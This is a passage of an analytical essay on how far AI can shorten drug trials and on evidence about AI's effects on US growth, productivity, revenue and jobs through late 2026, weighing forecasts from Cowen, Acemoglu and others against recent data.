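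Those standards also create a delay, because someone has to compare a simulation's predictions about liver damage, for example, with what happened to people. For known drugs, the results already exist, though often in companies' private files. For a new kind of drug, the first comparison has to wait for a trial. In its draft guidance on AI, the FDA judges each model by its intended use, so the guidance doesn't yet provide the general standard Amodei has asked for.

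Changing how trials are organised could save the most time. In a platform trial, several drugs share the same hospitals and placebo group, and new drugs can join as others leave. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses figures from a platform trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that combined phases 2 and 3. It assumes 37 months per drug instead of the typical 6.7 years for separate trials. The difference of more than three and a half years is longer than the whole discovery stage in the ten-year example. The design suits ALS because patients can decline measurably within six months, but it will not suit every disease. The first five drugs in the ALS trial also missed their main goal, so the design has mostly identified failures sooner.

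### How short a trial can be

Amodei argued in his 2024 essay that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. He expected AI to produce more effective drugs and better ways to measure their effects. He thought his forecast for biology could still hold if each drug took about a year from start to finish.

A trial needs fewer patients to detect a larger effect. In one of zasocitinib's trials, 61 percent of patients had at least a 90 percent improvement in their psoriasis, compared with 5 percent on placebo. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large needs only about ten patients in each group. If the drug had raised the rate from 5 to 10 percent, the trial would have needed more than 400 in each.

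Yet Takeda cites results from nearly 3,000 patients. One reason for testing so many is that a large benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to find. A company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. International guidelines for drugs that people take for years ask for about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them treated for a year. Regulators may reasonably accept much less data for a fatal disease with no treatment, but they have little reason to for psoriasis, because patients already have several good drugs.

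Better measurements could shorten the wait for evidence of benefit. Accelerated approval allows a company to rely on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, while it studies whether patients live longer. Drugs that receive it complete clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. But an early sign is useful only if it predicts that patients will benefit. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although its trials had not clearly shown that it helped patients think or remember. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued the drug in 2024. AI might find more reliable signs in the data, but researchers would still have to confirm them by following patients long enough to see whether they benefited.

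Sceptics have a strong case against a one-year timetable for most chronic diseases. Rentosertib's phase 3 treatment takes 52 weeks, not counting recruitment or earlier trials. Amodei also wrote that the Covid vaccines could arguably have been approved in about two months, but nobody had received a dose two months after Moderna settled its design. Approval by then would have meant relying on earlier research and animal data, and a regulator that relied on the same kind of evidence for Merck's candidates would have approved vaccines that barely worked.

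The sceptics' case is much weaker as a defence of drug development taking ten years. Much of that time goes on gaps between trials, slow recruitment and separate phases that companies could sometimes combine. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer and how to rethink regulatory institutions. The pandemic suggests that they should also look at funding, since regulators can permit parallel trials but someone has to pay for the ones that turn out to be useless. Governments paid for them during Covid, but most diseases have no similar arrangement, and a company with a promising phase 2 result has to raise the money for phase 3 itself.

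## Growth, productivity and jobs so far

Some work, like mathematics, is nearly all thinking, but much more of the economy's work, like drug trials, is not. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend mostly on how much the second kind will hold back the first. Cautious forecasters expect AI to add a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth, while some people at AI companies talk of the economy doubling within a year. US economic figures through the third quarter of 2026 look fairly ordinary, as most forecasters expected at this stage.

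### What each side expects

Tyler Cowen's estimate of AI's effect on growth has barely changed in three years. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), his estimate was still half a point in January 2026 because roughly half the economy, including government, healthcare, higher education and non-profits, resists change. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, he calls the number "very much a guess" and says it doesn't reflect pessimism about the models. He also points out that the world has far more potential researchers than it had in the 1960s, yet American growth was higher then.

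An extra half a percentage point of annual growth is hard to notice in any one year but adds up. In Cowen's example, an income of $80,000 grows to about $215,000 after 50 years at 2 percent a year, and to about $275,000 at 2.5 percent.

His division of the economy also shows why he finds explosive growth implausible. If half the economy doesn't change, the other half has to grow 20 points faster to add 10 points to the total. That would be hard to sustain because, as the fast half's products get cheaper, people tend to spend more of their income on the slow half, which then counts for more in the average. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

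Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied three numbers:

productivity gain = share of work AI can do × share of that worth automating × cost saving

With inputs of about 20, 23 and 14 percent, the formula gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.07 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got a much higher answer, which Karger and colleagues give as 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

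Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots and now look far too low. If AI could do 60 percent of the work, 80 percent of that were worth automating and the saving were 30 percent, the gain would be 14 percent over a decade, about 20 times his figure. But no plausible inputs would make the formula produce explosive growth, because it only counts savings on work people already do. It leaves out inventions made by AI and machines that build more machines.

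Those omissions are the core of the explosive-growth models. In most growth models, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can do the people's work too, that limit disappears, and an economy can use its output to build more machines and more "workers" at once. Suppose it invests a share *s* of its output, needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, and loses a fraction *d* of its capital to wear each year. Then:

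growth = *s*/*v* − *d*

With *s* at 25 percent, *v* at 3 and *d* at 5 percent, growth is an ordinary 3.3 percent a year, even though nobody works. With *s* at 40 percent, *v* at 1 and *d* at 10 percent, it is 30 percent. So full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. The machines also have to be cheap and quick to build, which is the physical bottleneck that Kording and Marinescu expect to last. Automated research could ease it by improving the machines' designs, and growth would then keep accelerating. Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, has a similar loop, in which computing power automates tasks and the extra output pays for more computing power.

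Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for this kind of growth. According to Karger and colleagues, they gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, and listed regulation and physical limits among the reasons for doubt. Moll and Imas cite bolder forecasts from people in the industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

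Most economists are much closer to Cowen. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and members of the public. Every group's median forecast for growth in the years to 2030 was about 2.5 percent. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. The economists' reasons include slow adoption, the years it takes to build power plants, and an ageing population, according to the survey team's summary.

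Most of the disagreement in the survey was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon such AI would exist. If that is right, the mathematical results of 2026 should have changed few minds about growth. But only a small fraction of the invited economists took part, and they answered before most of the year's advances.

The table puts these forecasts on one scale, assuming that growth without AI would be 2 percent.

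| Forecast | Annual US growth | Years for the economy to double | What holds growth back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | about 2.1% | 34 | AI can profitably do little of the work |
| Cowen | about 2.5% | 28 | Half the economy resists change |
| Karger and colleagues: economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 | Slow adoption, construction times, ageing |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% | 14 to 18 | Long delays between capability and growth |
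| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | under 3 | Little, once machines replace labour |

### Building data centres and using AI

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate had been 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to stronger consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out fuelled. One strong quarter is weak evidence that AI is raising growth, because quarterly rates vary widely. Growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, shows a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the current quarter.

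AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres and by helping people get more done. Spending on building data centres counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not they turn out to be useful. Growth from this spending stops when construction stops growing, and it is not evidence about the returns to intelligence.

Construction also adds less than the headlines suggest, because GDP measures what a country produces. If a company spends $100 on servers and $90 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $90, and GDP rises by $10. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, applies this to the whole boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment is running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He counts only the part above its earlier trend:

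| Third quarter of 2026 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Data-centre spending above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| Imported equipment | about −1.0% |
| Left for American producers | about 0.3% |

Furman then estimated the boom's effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which adds the knock-on effects and the response of interest rates. GDP was again about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Because the boom began in mid-2024, this amounts to between 0.1 and 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. Including the accompanying rise in share prices doubles the effect to 0.6 percent, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. These estimates exclude gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are just beginning to appear and are still debatable.

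Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that investment in computers and software and imports of AI-related equipment were about the same size in the growth accounts, with opposite signs. The official figures for the third quarter are consistent with this result, which probably explains two estimates that seem to conflict. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the contribution from investment, while Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports analysts' calculation that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth. Companies were hurrying to beat a tariff due in December, so imports may have been unusually high.

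The boom also takes resources from other projects. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that cannot find construction workers, and notes that prices for computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent.

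### How much people use AI, and what they pay

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Both can be true because such a survey counts a firm as a user whether it has reorganized around AI or has one manager who drafts emails with it. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

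Time savings are a closer measure of productivity. ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025) cites a St. Louis Fed finding that users of generative AI save about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. But people are poor judges of how much time they save, as METR's trial with programmers showed, and an hour saved raises output only if the worker does something useful with it.

Limited use is enough to explain AI's small effect on productivity so far, though why use is limited still needs explaining. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it made that work a third faster, and the share of tasks equals the share of hours worked, total output per hour would be about 1.4 percent higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point a year.

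Revenue is harder evidence than surveys, because customers have to pay. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. Multiplying by four gives annual rates to compare with GDP, which is about $33.6 trillion on Furman's figures:

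| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Billions of dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 68 | 0.20% |
| OpenAI's revenue | 40 | 0.12% |
| Both | 108 | 0.32% |
| US GDP | about 33,600 | 100% |

The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, so many buyers quickly found something worth paying for, or at least worth trying. This counts against the view that institutions block AI everywhere. But even if customers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the benefit would be only about 1 percent of GDP.

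Much of that benefit also does not show up in GDP until customers change what they produce. When a bank pays Anthropic $1 million for help with routine paperwork, Anthropic's contribution to GDP rises, but the bank's falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract what a firm buys from what it sells. Total GDP rises only when the bank serves more customers or frees staff who then produce something elsewhere.

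Revenue growth has slowed recently. Anthropic's fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Fortune. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Critics can fairly say that the most eager customers have already signed up. A chip shortage could also be holding sales back, since Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue figures alone can't show whether demand or supply is the limit. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still more than a fourfold increase in a year, and if Anthropic kept that up for two years, its revenue alone would be around 4 percent of GDP.

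### Productivity, pay and jobs

Gains from using AI should eventually appear in productivity, or output per hour worked. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (December 8, 2026) puts productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it was 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The full-year rate is higher than the 1.5 percent of the 2010s business cycle, but the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the improvement probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

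Optimists can cite non-financial corporations, whose productivity rose 5 percent over the year. But their profits also rose very fast, and a few suppliers selling scarce chips might account for part of that. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

These figures are too noisy to test a forecast like Cowen's. A month earlier, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) had given the year's growth as 2.1 percent, so one routine revision was more than half the size of the effect he predicts. Suppose that annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points. To distinguish an AI effect from chance, the average over several years has to move by about twice its margin of error, which takes this long:

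years needed = (2 × 1.5 / effect)²

| AI's effect on annual productivity growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 3 points | 1 |

This is a simplification, because it treats each year as independent and assumes that everyone knows what growth would have been without AI. But it shows that a forecast of explosive growth is easier to test than Cowen's. A few years of data could refute the explosive forecast once its date arrives, while confirming Cowen's could take longer than the rest of his career, even if he is exactly right.

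Labour's share of income has changed more clearly. Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter, the lowest figure since the BLS series began in 1947. Over the year, pay per hour rose 0.7 percent after inflation, less than a third as fast as productivity. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would a rise in companies' market power. The series can't distinguish between them because it records only how employers and workers divided the income.

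When an input is scarce and hard to replace, its owners usually collect a growing share of income. If human work were the bottleneck, workers' share would therefore probably be growing. More income currently seems to be going to shareholders instead, perhaps because chips are scarcer than people.

The studies of jobs that Karger and colleagues review also give mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard saw a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

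Call centres should be among the first employers to shrink, since talking to customers by phone or text requires no physical presence. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. That fall of about 2 percent a year is slow for work that chatbots can do much of. It is also uneven. The Straits Times reports that contact-centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Headcounts can't show whether AI caused a decline, or how many more people companies would have hired without it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These workers are no longer counted in call-centre employment, but they aren't counted as unemployed either.

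### Why ordinary productivity growth fits both views

Cowen would say that friction is still limiting AI's effects, and the executives' average of 1.5 hours a week using AI supports that view. The same firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 percent over the following three years, or just under half a percent a year.

People who expect faster change have three replies. One is that firms must reorganise before they gain from AI, as factories did with electricity, and reorganising costs money at first. AllMind's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over the Next Decade* (2026) reports a conference talk on this "J-curve", in which firms that adopted AI heavily could lose 1 to 2 percent of their productivity before they gained. If a third of the economy were 1.5 percent less productive for this reason and a sixth were already 3 percent more productive, total productivity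 would look unchanged.

Another reply is that the statistics miss some of the gains. If an AI model answers a legal question that someone would have paid a lawyer $300 to answer, GDP may fall even though the person is better off. Staff who spend months redesigning their company's work are making an investment, but statisticians mostly record it as a cost. Both effects are real, but statisticians also missed much of the value of search engines and online maps, so the missing gains can hide an acceleration only if they are growing.

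The most convincing reply is that capable agents are very new. By Karpathy's account, coding agents only began to work well around December 2025. The executives' survey came out in February 2026, Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, and the latest productivity figures end in September. So nearly all the evidence for friction describes chatbots or the first few months of agents. This reply will be much less convincing by the end of 2028, when agents will no longer be new.

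### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

GDP will be a poor guide to how useful AI is becoming, because the building boom could push it either way. Chinn writes in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) that the largest data-centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. If they spent all of it in the United States and imported three-quarters of the equipment and materials, GDP would rise by about 0.4 percent even if nobody used the new capacity. The macroeconomists surveyed expect growth to continue, but they think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and its stock-market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year. So growth could slow in 2027 even as AI becomes more useful.

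Other measures separate the two views better. The figures in this table are rough, since neither side has published forecasts in this form.

| By the end of 2028 | If friction holds | If the gains were only delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2% to 3% a year | 4% a year or more |
| Firms that adopted AI early | Little ahead of similar firms | Clearly ahead, and the gap is growing |
| Executives reporting no effect | Still a large majority | A minority |
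| OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue | Levels off well below 1% of GDP | Several percent of GDP |
| Hospitals, universities and government | Much as they are now | Measurably cheaper or faster |

The comparison between firms is the most useful, because it doesn't depend on interest rates or the building boom. A firm that reorganised around AI in 2025 should be past the bottom of the J-curve by 2027. If such firms are no better off than their rivals by then, reorganisation does not fully explain the delay. Researchers would have to account for good firms' tendency to adopt new tools first, which Yotzov and colleagues already find with AI.

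The last row matters most for Cowen, whose estimate depends on half the economy staying sluggish. A burst of productivity in software and finance alone would fit his view, but shorter waiting lists at hospitals that used AI to schedule operations would not.

Double-digit growth would come later, if at all. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds were four to one against, which implies a probability of about 20 percent, far higher than most of the economists' forecasts would suggest. Growth could still reach 15 percent after an ordinary 2027, but if productivity growth were still near 2 percent at the end of 2028, the economy would have only five years to reach a rate the United States has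 never sustained in peacetime.
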